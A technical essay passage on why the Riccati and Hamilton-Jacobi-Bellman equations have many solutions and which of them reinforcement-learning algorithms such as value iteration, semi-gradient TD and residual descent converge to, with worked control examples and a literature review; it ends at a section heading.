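When the coordinates interact, all six choices can produce a matrix. Consider a unit mass that a force u pushes along a line. Its position is x₁ and its velocity is x₂, so dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = u. Let the running cost be 4x₁² + 5x₂² + u². The eigenvalues of H are ±1 and ±2, and a reader can check by substitution that six matrices solve the Riccati equation:

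| Closed-loop eigenvalues | P, row by row | Symmetric? |
|---|---|---|
| −1 and −2 | [ 6, 2 ; 2, 3 ] | yes |
| −1 and 2 | [ 2, −2 ; −2, −1 ] | yes |
| 1 and −2 | [ −2, −2 ; −2, 1 ] | yes |
| 1 and 2 | [ −6, 2 ; 2, −3 ] | yes |
| 1 and −1 | [ 0, −4 ; −1, 0 ] | no |
| 2 and −2 | [ 0, −1 ; −4, 0 ] | no |

Both non-symmetric matrices give the function V(x) = −5x₁x₂. This function leaves a residual of −2.25x₁² in the HJB equation, so it is not a Bellman solution. You et al. write that any matrix satisfying the Riccati equation also solves the HJB equation, but their derivation uses 2Px as the gradient of xᵀPx. The gradient is (P + Pᵀ)x, which equals 2Px only if P is symmetric.

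A short calculation gives the size of the error in every such case. Split P into its symmetric part M = (P + Pᵀ)/2 and its skew part K = (P − Pᵀ)/2. The skew part adds nothing to xᵀPx, so V(x) = xᵀMx. Now average the Riccati equation for P with its own transpose. In the linear terms P becomes M, and the quadratic term becomes MSM + KSK, which gives

AᵀM + MA − MSM + Q = KSK.

The left side is the matrix of the HJB residual for V. Since Kᵀ = −K, the residual at a state x is

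δ(x) = −(Kx)ᵀS(Kx).

It is never positive, and it is zero at every state only if BᵀK = 0. In that case, subtracting the transposed Riccati equation from the original leaves AᵀK = −KA. Then BᵀAᵀK = −BᵀKA = 0, and repeating the step gives Bᵀ(Aᵀ)ⁿK = 0 for every n ≥ 1. If the system is controllable, K must therefore be zero, so no non-symmetric matrix solves the HJB equation.

This agrees with how mathematicians treat the Riccati equation. Rodman (1997), in *Non-Hermitian Solutions of Algebraic Riccati Equations*, notes that almost all of the literature assumes symmetric solutions (or Hermitian ones, their complex counterpart). The paper studies the others.

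### The corrected count

A solution P is symmetric exactly when its invariant subspace is Lagrangian, as Ammar and colleagues state. An n-dimensional subspace is Lagrangian if any two of its vectors (x, y) and (x′, y′) satisfy xᵀy′ − yᵀx′ = 0. For vectors (x, Px) and (x′, Px′), the left side equals xᵀ(P − Pᵀ)x′, which is zero for all x and x′ exactly when P is symmetric.

Because of the structure of H, the expression is zero for two eigenvectors unless their eigenvalues add up to zero. If all eigenvalues are distinct, it is nonzero for the eigenvectors of λ and −λ. A Lagrangian subspace must therefore take exactly one eigenvalue from each such pair, which gives 2ⁿ choices for n pairs. P1 is invertible for every choice. *Entropic fluctuations in thermally driven harmonic networks* (Jakšić, Pillet and Shirikyan, 2016) cites a theorem that, in a controllable system, matches symmetric solutions,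 which may have complex entries, one to one with invariant Lagrangian subspaces.

A value function must also be real, which can reduce the number further. Complex eigenvalues of H come in groups of four: λ, its complex conjugate, and the negatives of both. For a real symmetric solution, a choice that includes λ must also include its conjugate and leave out the negatives of both (Rosinberg, Tarjus and Munakata, 2024, *Fluctuations of dynamical observables in linear diffusions with time delay*). Each group therefore offers two options, whereas two real pairs would offer four. Maier and Stein, in *Asymptotic Exit Location Distributions in the Stochastic Exit Problem*, give the total as 2ᵏ solutions, where k is the number of real pairs plus the number of complex groups.

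| State variables n | C(2n, n) | Symmetric solutions, all eigenvalues real | Symmetric solutions, as many complex groups as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 70 | 16 | 4 |
| 6 | 924 | 64 | 8 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 1,024 | 32 |

The last two columns assume distinct eigenvalues. In both, each row has only one stabilising solution, and the number of undesired solutions still grows exponentially with n, but it is much smaller than the binomial count. For n = 10 and real eigenvalues, there are 1,023 undesired solutions instead of 184,755. These range from ten solutions that leave only one of the ten closed-loop eigenvalues unstable to one that makes all ten unstable. The count alone does not determine how often training ends at an undesired solution, because that depends on the learning algorithm.

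The mass on a line shows how the number can change without any change to the dynamics. Keep the weight of 4 on position and vary the weight on velocity:

| Weight on velocity | Eigenvalues of H | Real solutions of the Riccati equation | Symmetric ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±1, ±2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | ±1.414, each twice | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 ± i, −1 ± i | 2 | 2 |

With no weight on velocity, the system is still controllable and observable and H is still diagonalisable, but only two real matrices of any kind solve the Riccati equation. The proof in You et al. misses such cases because it assumes that all eigenvalues of H are real, although their lemma rules out only zero and purely imaginary eigenvalues.

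With a weight of 4, H is not diagonalisable. You and colleagues say in a footnote that their results remain the same in this case, but the number of solutions falls to three. Kučera gives a formula that covers this case. If the stabilising closed-loop matrix has real eigenvalues with multiplicities m₁, m₂ and so on, and only one independent eigenvector for each distinct eigenvalue, there are (m₁ + 1)(m₂ + 1)… symmetric solutions. This gives 2 + 1 = 3 here and 2ⁿ when all multiplicities are one.

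This formula also shows that the number of solutions usually, but not always, grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In a chain of ten integrators, each state variable is the rate of change of the one before it, and the input drives the last. If the state weights in the running cost are the binomial coefficients 1, 10, 45, 120, 210, 252, 210, 120, 45 and 10, the optimal closed-loop system has the eigenvalue −1 ten times with a single eigenvector. The Riccati equation then has 11 symmetric solutions. Almost any small change in the weights separates the eigenvalues, and the equation then has between 32 and 1,024 symmetric solutions.

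### The stabilising solution is the largest

Kučera states that the stabilising solution P₊ is at least as large as every other symmetric solution P, meaning that xᵀP₊x ≥ xᵀPx at every state x. This follows because, for any Bellman solution V and any policy, V(x₀) is at most the cost up to time T plus V(x(T)). Under the stabilising policy, the state tends to zero as T grows, so V(x(T)) also tends to zero and the cost tends to x₀ᵀP₊x₀. Every undesired quadratic solution therefore underestimates the stabilising policy's cost at some states and never overestimates it.

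With a velocity weight of 5, the lowest cost of returning the mass from rest at x₁ = 1 is 6. The three undesired solutions give 2, −2 and −6 for the same state. A value of 2 looks plausible, so checking one starting state, or several similar ones, may not expose the error.

But if the system is controllable and observable, every undesired quadratic solution is negative at some state, because a nonnegative Bellman solution is never smaller than the value function xᵀP₊x, and no quadratic solution is larger. For example, the solution that gives 2 at rest equals −1 at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1.

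Without observability, undesired solutions can be nonnegative everywhere. Kučera gives an example with two unstable coordinates, dx₁/dt = 2x₁ + u₁ and dx₂/dt = x₂ + u₂, and a running cost that penalises only the inputs. The Riccati equation has four solutions: diag(4, 2), diag(4, 0), diag(0, 2) and the zero matrix. The largest is still the stabilising one, while diag(4, 0) and diag(0, 2) each stabilise one coordinate and leave the other uncontrolled. Kučera also includes a terminal cost of (x₁ + x₂)², which makes the lowest cost over an infinite horizon 4x₁² + 2x₂², corresponding to the largest solution. Without the terminal cost, the value function would be zero, as in the one-dimensional problem with cost u².

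Kučera also describes how the remaining solutions are ordered. When the eigenvalues are real and distinct, one solution is at least as large as another exactly when it has every stable eigenvalue that the other has. The solution that makes every closed-loop eigenvalue unstable is therefore the smallest. Many pairs of solutions in between cannot be ordered. For the mass, for example, the solution with eigenvalues −1 and 2 is larger than the one with 1 and −2 at some states and smaller at others.

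### The two-dimensional example with a ring of solutions

You and colleagues work out one example in full, with A, B, Q and R all equal to the 2 × 2 identity matrix. The Riccati equation becomes 2P − P² + I = 0, which is the same as

(P − I)² = 2I.

A symmetric matrix P − I satisfies this equation exactly when each of its eigenvalues is √2 or −√2. That leaves three kinds of solution:

- If both are √2, P = 2.414 I. This is the stabilising solution, under which the state decays like e^(−1.414t) in every direction.
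- If both are −√2, P = −0.414 I. This solution is negative definite, meaning that V is negative everywhere except at the target, and the state grows like e^(1.414t) in every direction.
- If one is √2 and the other −√2, V equals 2.414 times the squared distance along some line through the target minus 0.414 times the squared distance perpendicular to it. The state decays along the line and grows perpendicular to it.

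The line in the mixed case can point in any direction, so there are infinitely many mixed solutions. With φ for the angle of the line, they are

P = I + √2 [ cos 2φ, sin 2φ ; sin 2φ, −cos 2φ ].

As φ runs from 0 to 180 degrees, the entries of P trace a ring. You et al. describe it by P = [ z, b ; b, 2 − z ] with b = √(2z + 1 − z²) and z strictly between −0.414 and 2.414. This formula covers only the half where b is positive. On the other half b is negative, and the two halves meet at diag(2.414, −0.414) and diag(−0.414, 2.414). A solution on the ring brings the state to the target only if the state starts exactly on the line.

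The ring arises because H has only two distinct eigenvalues, √2 and −√2, each with two independent eigenvectors. Any combination of two eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue is again an eigenvector, so there is a continuum of subspaces to choose from. Maier and Stein give this as the general condition for infinitely many real symmetric solutions, and Kučera finds a similar ring for A = 0. The problem also looks identical after any rotation of the plane, so rotating one mixed solution has to produce another. You and colleagues instead attribute the ring to choices of eigenvectors for which P1 is singular, but the same kind of choice gives a singular P1 for the system with A = diag(1, 2), which has no ring.

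The ring disappears as soon as the two coordinates differ. For A = diag(1, 1.01), only four symmetric solutions remain, all of them diagonal. The functions on the old ring still almost satisfy the HJB equation. Their residual is 0.02x₂ times the second entry of Px, and its absolute value is at most about 0.05 times the squared distance from the target. Training never reduces the residual to exactly zero, so a network may settle near functions that are not among the four solutions.

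### Solutions that are not quadratic, and nonlinear systems

All these numbers count quadratic functions. A neural network can represent many others, and the HJB equation has further smooth solutions on a bounded region. For the two-dimensional example, the HJB equation says that the vector ∇V/2 − x must have length √2|x| at every state, where ∇V is the gradient of V. The following function meets this condition, as a reader can check by differentiating:

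V(x) = x₁² + x₂² + √2 · √((x₁² − x₂² − 9)² + 4x₁²x₂²).

This function is smooth everywhere except at the points (3, 0) and (−3, 0), which lie outside the square from −2 to 2 that You and colleagues used for training. Its residual is exactly zero inside the square, but its greedy policy takes the state to one of those two points from any start with x₁ ≠ 0. Replacing 9 by any larger number gives another such solution, so there are infinitely many. A training region therefore has even more Bellman solutions than You and colleagues suggest, and counting eigenvectors does not reveal the additional ones.

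Nobody in this literature gives a comparable count for nonlinear systems. A paper by You and colleagues considers dynamics that are linear in the input but not in the state, with a quadratic cost on the input. The minimisation in the HJB equation can then be solved explicitly, which leaves a partial differential equation for V. The paper calls this equation elliptic and refers to textbooks on elliptic equations for its general solutions. But the equation contains only first derivatives of V, while the elliptic equations in those textbooks contain second derivatives. Noise in the dynamics would add second-derivative terms.

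The linear theory does apply near the target if V has zero slope and continuous second derivatives there. The second-order terms of the HJB equation then form the Riccati equation of the linearised system, with half the matrix of second derivatives of V in place of P. If that system has distinct real eigenvalues, there are 2ⁿ possible matrices, and one of them stabilises the system near the target.

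It is harder to tell which of these local solutions extend further. Maier and Stein met this difficulty when studying how weak noise drives a system out of a stable state. In their problem, the function that measures how hard each state is to reach satisfies a similar first-order equation, and they used the Riccati equation to study it near equilibrium points. They found that the solution typically has no second derivatives at a saddle point, where the system is stable in one direction and unstable in another. They also describe how the surface formed by states and their slopes can fold back on itself, so that one state has several candidate slopes. The evidence that undesired solutions matter for nonlinear systems such as a cart-pole or a drone therefore comes from experiments rather than from counting solutions.

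## Which solution a learning algorithm reaches

You and colleagues use the number of Bellman solutions to predict how training will end. Because most solutions are undesired, they write, it is "more likely for the network to converge to undesired solution". Their argument has four steps:

1. The Bellman equation of a linear-quadratic problem has many solutions, and only one of them is stabilising.
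2. Every solution has zero TD residual at every state.
3. A generic network that learns by reducing the residual may therefore end at any of them.
4. Since most of them are undesired, training will usually end at an undesired one.

Linear-quadratic problems do have many solutions with zero residual, although usually at most 2ⁿ rather than at least C(2n, n). But the conclusion doesn't follow from the count. Training changes the initial weights by a fixed rule, so how often it reaches a solution depends on how many of the possible initial weights lead there. These weights form the solution's basin of attraction. Training can be more likely to reach one solution with a large basin than any of a thousand with tiny ones. A solution may also have almost no basin because the learning rule moves the weights away from it after any small disturbance, in which case training will almost never end there,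 even though the residual is zero.

Researchers who train networks on other differential equations also find that the starting point affects which solution the network reaches. *Hierarchical randomized neural networks for efficiently and accurately finding multiple solutions* (2026) assumes that each solution has its own region of convergence and looks for more solutions by choosing new initial guesses. In *Improved Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Model Ensembles* (2022), two networks with the same architecture but different random seeds reached different wrong answers to one equation. Each answer was correct near the initial conditions but followed a simpler solution farther away. The paper suggests that simple solutions attract such networks, regardless of how many such solutions there are.

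### Three algorithms on the one-dimensional problem

You and colleagues do not compute any basins of attraction. For the one-dimensional problem, with dx/dt = x + u and running cost x² + u², a reader can find them by hand. Let the candidate function be V(x) = px², so that p is the only weight. The TD residual is then (1 + 2p − p²)x², and the three algorithms change p as follows:

- Value iteration over a short time step h replaces p by about p + h(1 + 2p − p²).
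- The semi-gradient update adds the residual times ∂V/∂p = x². Averaged over the training states, this is a positive multiple of 1 + 2p − p².
- Residual descent moves downhill on the loss ½(1 + 2p − p²)², so its direction is 2(p − 1)(1 + 2p − p²), again up to a positive factor.

The expression 1 + 2p − p² is positive between its two roots and negative outside them. Value iteration and the semi-gradient update therefore move p towards 2.414 from any start above −0.414, and away from both roots from any start below −0.414. For residual descent, both roots are minima with zero loss, separated by a local maximum at p = 1, so it reaches the stabilising root (2.414) from starts above 1 and the undesired root (−0.414) from starts below 1.

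| Start p | Growth rate of the state, 1 − p | Direction, value iteration and semi-gradient | End point | Direction, residual descent | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 2.414 | −8 | 2.414 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.75 | 2.414 | 1.75 | 2.414 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2.414 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.414 | −2 | −0.414 |
| −1 | 2 | −2 | −∞ | 8 | −0.414 |

The row for p = 0 is the most important because a candidate function that is zero everywhere is a natural starting point. From there, value iteration and the semi-gradient update reach the stabilising solution, but residual descent reaches the undesired one. The two solutions are the same for every algorithm, so from this starting point the choice of algorithm determines whether learning ends at the wrong one.

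All three algorithms fail when started at p = −1. Value iteration and the semi-gradient update send p to minus infinity, which an engineer would notice. Residual descent settles at p = −0.414 with a residual near zero, so its failure could be mistaken for success.

The end points in the table assume small steps. With larger steps, residual descent can jump over the divide at p = 1 and converge to the undesired solution, even from a start on the correct side. At p = 4, for example, the update direction is −42, so a step size of 0.1 takes p to −0.2 in one update, and from there it converges to −0.414.

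### Why residual descent can move the wrong way

The direction of residual descent is the semi-gradient direction multiplied by −2(1 − p), where 1 − p is the growth rate of the closed-loop system under the current greedy policy. The two algorithms therefore move p in the same direction if that policy makes the state shrink, and in opposite directions if it makes the state grow.

To see why, suppose the residual is positive, meaning that V does not fall fast enough along the trajectory to account for the running cost. Raising p raises V at the current state and at the states the system visits next. When the state is shrinking, the current value rises more than the later ones, so V falls faster and the residual gets smaller. When the state is growing, the later values rise more and the residual gets larger, so residual descent lowers p instead. This reduces the error in the equation but makes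 the controller worse, because a lower p means a higher growth rate. The semi-gradient update ignores the change in the later values and raises p in both cases.

The same comparison applies to any differentiable network. Let φ(x) = ∂V/∂w be the sensitivity of the network's output to its weights. In discrete time, the semi-gradient update multiplies the residual by φ(x), and residual descent multiplies it by φ(x) − γφ(x⁺). For a single weight, if φ grows by a factor of more than 1/γ from x to the next state x⁺, the two rules move the weight in opposite directions.

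If the value function starts at zero everywhere, its greedy policy applies no input, provided that inputs cost something. The first step of residual descent then depends on how the system behaves without control. For dx/dt = ax + u with the same running cost, the dividing point is p = a. The starting point p = 0 is therefore on the correct side if the system returns to the target without control (a < 0), and on the wrong side if it needs stabilising (a > 0).

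A fixed discount does not solve this problem. In the example with a = 1, discounting moves the dividing point from 1 to 1 − 1/(2τ), which is below zero only if τ is less than 0.5. With τ that small, the state diverges even under the optimal policy. Some methods therefore change the discount during training.

In discrete time, the dividing point need not lie halfway between the solutions. For x⁺ = x + u with cost x² + u² and no discounting, the stabilising solution is p = 1.618 and the undesired one is p = −0.618, but the dividing point for residual descent is p = 0. Starting from p = 0.3, residual descent reaches the stabilising solution even though the undesired one is closer. Starting from p = 0, it does not move, because the greedy input is zero and the next state equals the current one. This makes φ(x) − φ(x⁺), and therefore the gradient, zero even though the residual is x². Value iteration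 from p = 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.615, and converges to 1.618.

### Many state variables

Suppose a system consists of n separate copies of the one-dimensional problem, and the candidate function is V(x) = p₁x₁² + … + pₙxₙ². There are 2ⁿ solutions of this form. When residual descent trains each coordinate separately, it reaches the stabilising solution only if every pᵢ starts above 1. If the starting values are independent and each has probability q of being above 1, the probability that all of them are is qⁿ. The same formula holds for value iteration, except that q is the probability of starting above −0.414.

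The table gives this chance for starting values drawn from a normal distribution:

| Algorithm | Mean and standard deviation of each p | q | n = 2 | n = 6 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual descent | 0 and 1 | 0.159 | 0.025 | 0.00002 | 0.00000001 |
| Residual descent | 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| Residual descent | 3 and 1 | 0.977 | 0.955 | 0.871 | 0.794 |
| Value iteration | 0 and 1 | 0.661 | 0.436 | 0.083 | 0.016 |
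| Value iteration | 0 and 0.1 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9998 | above 0.9998 |

The exponential imbalance that You et al. describe reappears here, but it depends on initialisation. Counting solutions gives a 1/2ⁿ chance of success, which is correct only if half of the starting values lie above the threshold. With n = 10 and residual descent, moving the average starting value from 0 to 3 raises the chance of success from one in a hundred million to almost 80 percent, even though the number of solutions stays at 1,024.

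Residual descent has the same thresholds when all coordinates are trained together on one shared residual. The gradient for pᵢ is still a multiple of pᵢ − 1, so small steps cannot move pᵢ across 1.

This calculation does not cover neural networks. It allows only sums of squares, which excludes the non-quadratic solutions that a network can represent. It also gives each coordinate its own weight, whereas changing one weight in a network changes V at many states and in many directions at once. The same reversal of direction can occur at individual states when a network is trained, but nobody has shown how often this decides the outcome. In experiments by You and colleagues, a network trained by residual descent on the mean squared residual tended to reach the solution with −0.414 in every direction under two common initialisation schemes. The calculation predicts the same for small starting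 values of p.

### The Riccati flow and its starting points

Control theorists have known for decades what value iteration does to quadratic functions in any number of dimensions. With V(x) = xᵀPx, S = BR⁻¹Bᵀ and very short time steps, value iteration follows the Riccati differential equation

dP/ds = AᵀP + PA − PSP + Q,

where s is the time over which the algorithm has accumulated cost. The matrix P stops changing exactly when it solves the Riccati equation.

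To test whether a solution P is attracting, add a small symmetric disturbance Δ. To first order, it obeys

dΔ/ds = A_cᵀΔ + ΔA_c, with A_c = A − SP.

The matrix A_c describes the closed-loop system under the greedy policy for P. Every small disturbance dies out if that system is stable, but some grow if A_c has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. The stabilising solution is therefore the only attracting one when H has no eigenvalues on the imaginary axis. For value iteration on quadratic functions, the control-engineering and machine-learning meanings of "stable" coincide.

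Schneider (1973), in *Global aspects of the matrix Riccati equation*, studied the whole flow rather than the neighbourhood of one solution. Each matrix P corresponds to the subspace of pairs (x, Px), so the equation describes a motion on a Grassmann manifold, the set of all subspaces of a given dimension. Schneider gave necessary conditions for this motion to be a Morse-Smale system. Such a system has finitely many equilibria and periodic orbits, none of them borderline between attracting and repelling, and meets a further condition on how the paths between them cross. If the motion is Morse-Smale, a Riccati equation with constant coefficients has a unique asymptotically stable equilibrium, and small changes in the coefficients do not alter the overall pattern. The two-dimensional example with a ring of solutions is not Morse-Smale because it has infinitely many equilibria, but the test with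 Δ shows that its stabilising solution is still the only attracting one.

An attracting solution does not necessarily attract every starting function. *Convergence of the time-invariant Riccati differential equation and LQ-problem* (Callier, Winkin and Willems, 1994) shows that, from a nonnegative starting function xᵀP₀x, the flow reaches the stabilising solution exactly when P₀ − P₋ is positive definite, where P₋ is the smallest solution. This result assumes that the system is controllable and H has no eigenvalues on the imaginary axis. If the system is also observable, P₋ is negative definite, so the flow reaches the stabilising solution from every nonnegative start, including zero. The paper also proves that the distance to the stabilising solution eventually shrinks exponentially, at twice the decay rate of the slowest closed-loop motion. In the one-dimensional problem, this rate is 2.83.

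Without a cost on the state, some nonnegative initial value functions do not lead to the stabilising solution. In Kučera's example with two unstable coordinates and a cost on the inputs only, the flow from (x₁ + x₂)² converges to 4x₁², which leaves x₂ uncontrolled. Any positive definite initial value function would have led to the stabilising solution. In another of Kučera's examples, the uncontrolled state spirals outwards. If value iteration starts from x₁², the matrix P approaches a repeating cycle instead of converging.

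If the starting value is too negative, the flow diverges in finite time. *The Riccati Characteristic Equation* (2026) illustrates this with dv/dt = −v² + 4, whose constant solutions are 2 and −2. Solutions that start above −2 converge to 2, while those that start below it reach minus infinity in finite time. In the one-dimensional control problem, a solution that starts at p = −1 reaches minus infinity at s ≈ 0.62. *Mean Escape Time of Switched Riccati Differential Equations* (2022) explains that the matrix P stops existing at such a moment, but the motion on the Grassmann manifold continues. In the example with v, the solution then returns from plus infinity and converges to 2. A training program can't follow this path because its weights would have to pass through infinity.

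Discrete-time value iteration fails more abruptly. For x⁺ = x + u with cost x² + u², starting from the value estimate px² with p = −0.7 gives p = −1.33 after one step. The estimated cost then falls without bound as the input grows, so the minimum in the Bellman equation no longer exists.

These results are for exact value iteration on quadratic functions. An algorithm that learns from data can converge from a narrower range of starting functions, even when the system is linear. *Reinforcement Learning Applied to Linear Quadratic Regulation* describes a variant of Q-learning that converges to the optimal Q-function, which gives the lowest total cost after a particular first input, only if it starts nearby. The paper presents this limited convergence as a pitfall of combining nonlinear approximators with dynamic programming.

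### Neural networks trained with both updates

Yin, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *An Experimental Comparison Between Temporal Difference and Residual Gradient*, tested whether the choice of update affects which solution a neural network reaches in training. They used four small deterministic problems: a grid world with traps and a goal, and the standard control tasks Cart Pole, Mountain Car and Acrobot. In each trial, they trained two copies of a network with the same initial weights on the same fixed data, one with the semi-gradient update and one with residual descent. The networks had hidden layers of 512, 1,024 and 1,024 units and estimated reward instead of cost, so higher values are better.

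Yin and colleagues ran the grid world 80 times with different initial weights. Residual descent learned a bad policy in 38 runs, and the semi-gradient update learned a good one in all 80. In one pair of runs, the squared residual was about 10⁻⁹ for residual descent's bad policy and about 10⁻⁵ for the good one, so the run with the worse policy had solved the equation more accurately. They ran the other three tasks ten times each, and the semi-gradient update earned more reward on all three.

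In the grid world, the reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −0.01 for each ordinary step, and the discount factor γ was 0.95. The task ends at the goal, so no reward can follow and the correct value there is zero. But Yin and colleagues did not set this value to zero, and the data contained no transitions that could determine it. The Bellman equation therefore had a different exact solution for every value the network might assign to the goal.

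Early in training, the state next to the goal has a target that is higher than the network's prediction. The semi-gradient update raises the prediction, whereas residual descent also lowers the target by reducing the value of the goal. In the run that Yin and colleagues analyse, the goal's value fell to −1.26, which cancels the reward for reaching it, since 1 − 0.95 × 1.26 is about −0.2. A policy that wanders forever without reaching the goal is also worth −0.01/(1 − 0.95) = −0.2. All states outside the goal and the traps then had nearly the same value, so the learned values did not indicate a route to the goal.

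Yin and colleagues trained a network using only the term that residual descent has and the semi-gradient update lacks. The goal ended up with the lowest value of any state and the three traps with the highest. They also took a network that had learned a bad policy under residual descent and continued training it with the semi-gradient update. The loss rose sharply at first, but after 30,000 steps the network had a good policy. This suggests that the bad solution was not an attractor for the semi-gradient update. However, the Adam optimiser may have helped the network leave that solution, because it rescales gradients and can take sizeable steps even when the residual is tiny.

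On Cart Pole, residual descent learned a bad policy every time, even though its mean loss was 0.017, compared with 0.138 for the semi-gradient update. But the semi-gradient update did not find the correct values either. Letting the pole fall earned −5 and ended the task, so the last state before the fall should have a value of −5. Networks trained with the semi-gradient update gave such states an average value of about −30. This error did no harm because it only pushed the controller further toward avoiding falls.

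The experiment is good evidence that two algorithms can reach different solutions from the same weights and data. It is weaker evidence about linear-quadratic control, because the grid world's extra solutions came from missing values at the terminal states, not from a growing state. Setting those values to zero would have left only one solution. Yin and colleagues also chose discount factors low enough for both methods to converge, so their comparison excludes cases where the semi-gradient update diverges. Repeating the grid world and Cart Pole experiments with lower discount factors, and with data that the networks collected themselves, gave similar results.

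*Probing Implicit Bias in Semi-gradient Q-learning* (2024) mathematically compares the semi-gradient update with residual descent in a problem with two weights. Where the preferred action switches, the direction of the semi-gradient update changes continuously, whereas the direction of residual descent can jump. The two updates therefore follow different landscapes over the weights, even though both are computed from the same residual.

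### Guarantees for residual descent

Theorems about residual descent usually assume conditions under which there is only one solution, so they don't address which solution it reaches. Lee and Yang study residual minimisation for problems in which the algorithm has to find the best action as well as the value. They prove that when a table stores a separate value for every state and action, the squared residual has exactly one stationary point, the optimal Q-function. Their version of gradient descent converges to it from any start. With linear approximation there can be several stationary points, and they prove only that the algorithm's limit points are among them.

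Their formula for the gradient shows why the table is a special case. The gradient is the residual multiplied by the transpose of γM − I, where M contains the probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to another under the greedy policy. Each row of M sums to one, so every eigenvalue of γM has magnitude less than one and γM − I is invertible. The gradient can therefore be zero only if the residual is zero. In the one-dimensional control problem, the factor 2(1 − p) takes the place of γM − I, but it is zero at p = 1 and changes sign there.

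The theorems of Lee and Yang assume finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below one and, for the approximate case, linear features. Computing Lee and Yang's gradients also requires the transition probabilities, which a learning system usually doesn't know. The theorems' assumptions exclude the undesired solutions that You and colleagues found, so the two papers do not conflict. *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) also considers only bounded functions, among which the Bellman equation has a single solution, and gives that uniqueness as its reason for measuring the residual.

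In *Analysis and Optimisation of Bellman Residual Errors with Neural Function Approximation*, Gottwald, Gronauer and colleagues (2022) analyse neural networks and also consider continuous states, which brings their work closer to practice. They show that a network with more weights than necessary can avoid local minima with a nonzero residual if a zero-residual solution exists and the loss meets certain conditions. But they evaluate a fixed policy with bounded rewards, a bounded state space and a discount factor below one, so the equation has only one solution. In an undiscounted linear-quadratic problem, the undesired solutions are global minima of the loss, and adding weights would not remove them.

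### Where the semi-gradient update diverges

The semi-gradient update is less safe than the one-dimensional example suggests, as a standard textbook example shows. A network has a single weight w and assigns the value w to one state and 2w to the next. Every reward from the first state onward is zero, and γ is 0.9. The correct weight is therefore zero, and the residual at the first state is 0.9 × 2w − w = 0.8w.

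When training uses only the first state and a step size of 0.1, each semi-gradient update multiplies w by 1.08, because raising the prediction raises the target even more. After 100 updates, w is about 2,200 times its starting value. Each residual descent update multiplies w by 0.936, so after 100 updates w is about a thousandth of its starting value.

Here too, the network's output grows faster along the trajectory than the discount shrinks it, and the semi-gradient update moves away from a function with zero residual. In the control problem, that function was the undesired solution −0.414x², so moving away from it was useful, but in this example it is the correct value function. The update moves away from functions that grow this way along the trajectories in the data, whether or not they are correct, and the correct value function can be one of them if the network's features are badly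 chosen.

Several authors prefer residual descent for this reason. *Policy Learning for Individualized Treatment Regimes on Infinite Time Horizon* (2023) notes that temporal-difference learning can often diverge with nonlinear approximators such as deep networks, while gradient descent on the squared residual converges to a local minimum. Lee and Yang note that value iteration may also fail to converge when each step fits its result to a fixed set of linear features. In their example, this method becomes unstable, while a smoothed form of residual descent converges and yields a usable policy.

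Settai and colleagues restore convergence for very wide networks by adding noise and regularisation. These additions also lead the semi-gradient update to a single limit, whatever the starting weights.

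## What experiments on small control problems found

Five research groups have trained networks on the Bellman equation of a small control problem and obtained a wrong function. All five minimised the residual directly and knew the equations of motion, so noise from sampled transitions did not cause their failures. The experiments don't show how the semi-gradient update would have performed on the same problems.

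### The car on the hill

The oldest of these experiments used a standard two-dimensional task in which a car with limited thrust has to reach the top of a hill. In *Gradient Descent Approaches to Neural-Net-Based Solutions of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equation*, Munos, Baird and Moore (1999) derived a gradient descent rule for the HJB equation with given boundary values and used it to train a network. Both the learned value function and the resulting controller were poor. The HJB equation has many generalised solutions (functions that have a gradient almost everywhere and satisfy the equation there), and Munos and colleagues thought gradient descent had converged to one of these instead of the value function. They illustrated the problem on a one-dimensional task. Munos (2000), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning in the Continuous Case*, again concluded that gradient descent can miss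 the optimal control in this way.

A one-dimensional example, not theirs, shows how little the residual can reveal. A point moves between 0 and 1 at a speed of at most 1 and pays one unit of cost per unit of time until it reaches either end. The value function is the time to the nearer end, min(x, 1 − x), and the HJB equation is |V′| = 1 with V = 0 at both ends. For any h between 0 and 0.5, the function

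V(x) = min(x, 1 − x, h + |x − 0.5|)

also satisfies the equation except at three kinks. It has a valley at x = 0.5, as if the point could leave there for a price of h. With h = 0, the value in the middle is 0 instead of 0.5.

A smooth network has to round off the kinks. If its slope changes steadily from 1 to −1 over a width w, each kink adds w/3 to the mean squared residual. For w = 0.001, the loss is about 0.0003 for the value function and about 0.001 for the false functions. The false functions all have the same loss until h is so close to 0.5 that the kinks merge, so descent gets almost no signal to raise the valley. It can still reduce the loss by sharpening the kinks.

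Eight years later, *Least Squares Solutions of the HJB Equation With Neural Network Value-Function Approximators* (Tassa and Erez, 2007) used the same car-on-the-hill problem. In this version, the car receives a reward of −1 for leaving the track on the left and 1 minus half its speed for leaving it on the right, at the top of the hill. All other rewards are zero. The value function has a jump along one curve in the state space and a kink along another.

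Tassa and Erez also minimised the squared HJB residual, but with the Levenberg–Marquardt method, which uses approximate second derivatives of the loss. They found that the loss was far more sensitive to some combinations of weights than to others, and suspected that this is why stochastic gradient descent performs badly on such problems. They placed 2,000 training points inside the state space, 400 on edges where the car must leave it, and 200 on edges where they altered the dynamics to keep the car inside.

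On its own, this method sometimes failed too. The network oscillated near the jump in the value function, and this could grow into a false bump that moved to a point where the car stands still, about halfway between the centre of the track and its left edge. Tassa and Erez removed the bump by adding a second-derivative term to the equation, as if the motion were noisy, and gradually reducing it during training. A network with 800 weights then produced a value function comparable to the 1999 study's nearly optimal grid solution, which had 66,000 parameters, and apparently far better than that study's network solution. Training took about 100 iterations, or ten minutes.

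This success doesn't show why the 1999 network failed. The added term excludes false valleys, which supports the explanation of Munos and colleagues. But the term also smooths out the jump, which makes the function easier for a network to represent, and Tassa and Erez used a stronger optimiser. With the term held fixed, the residual was more than ten times smaller than for the final sharp function. The two residuals come from different equations, so the comparison shows only that the smoothed problem is easier to fit.

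### Linear systems with known solutions

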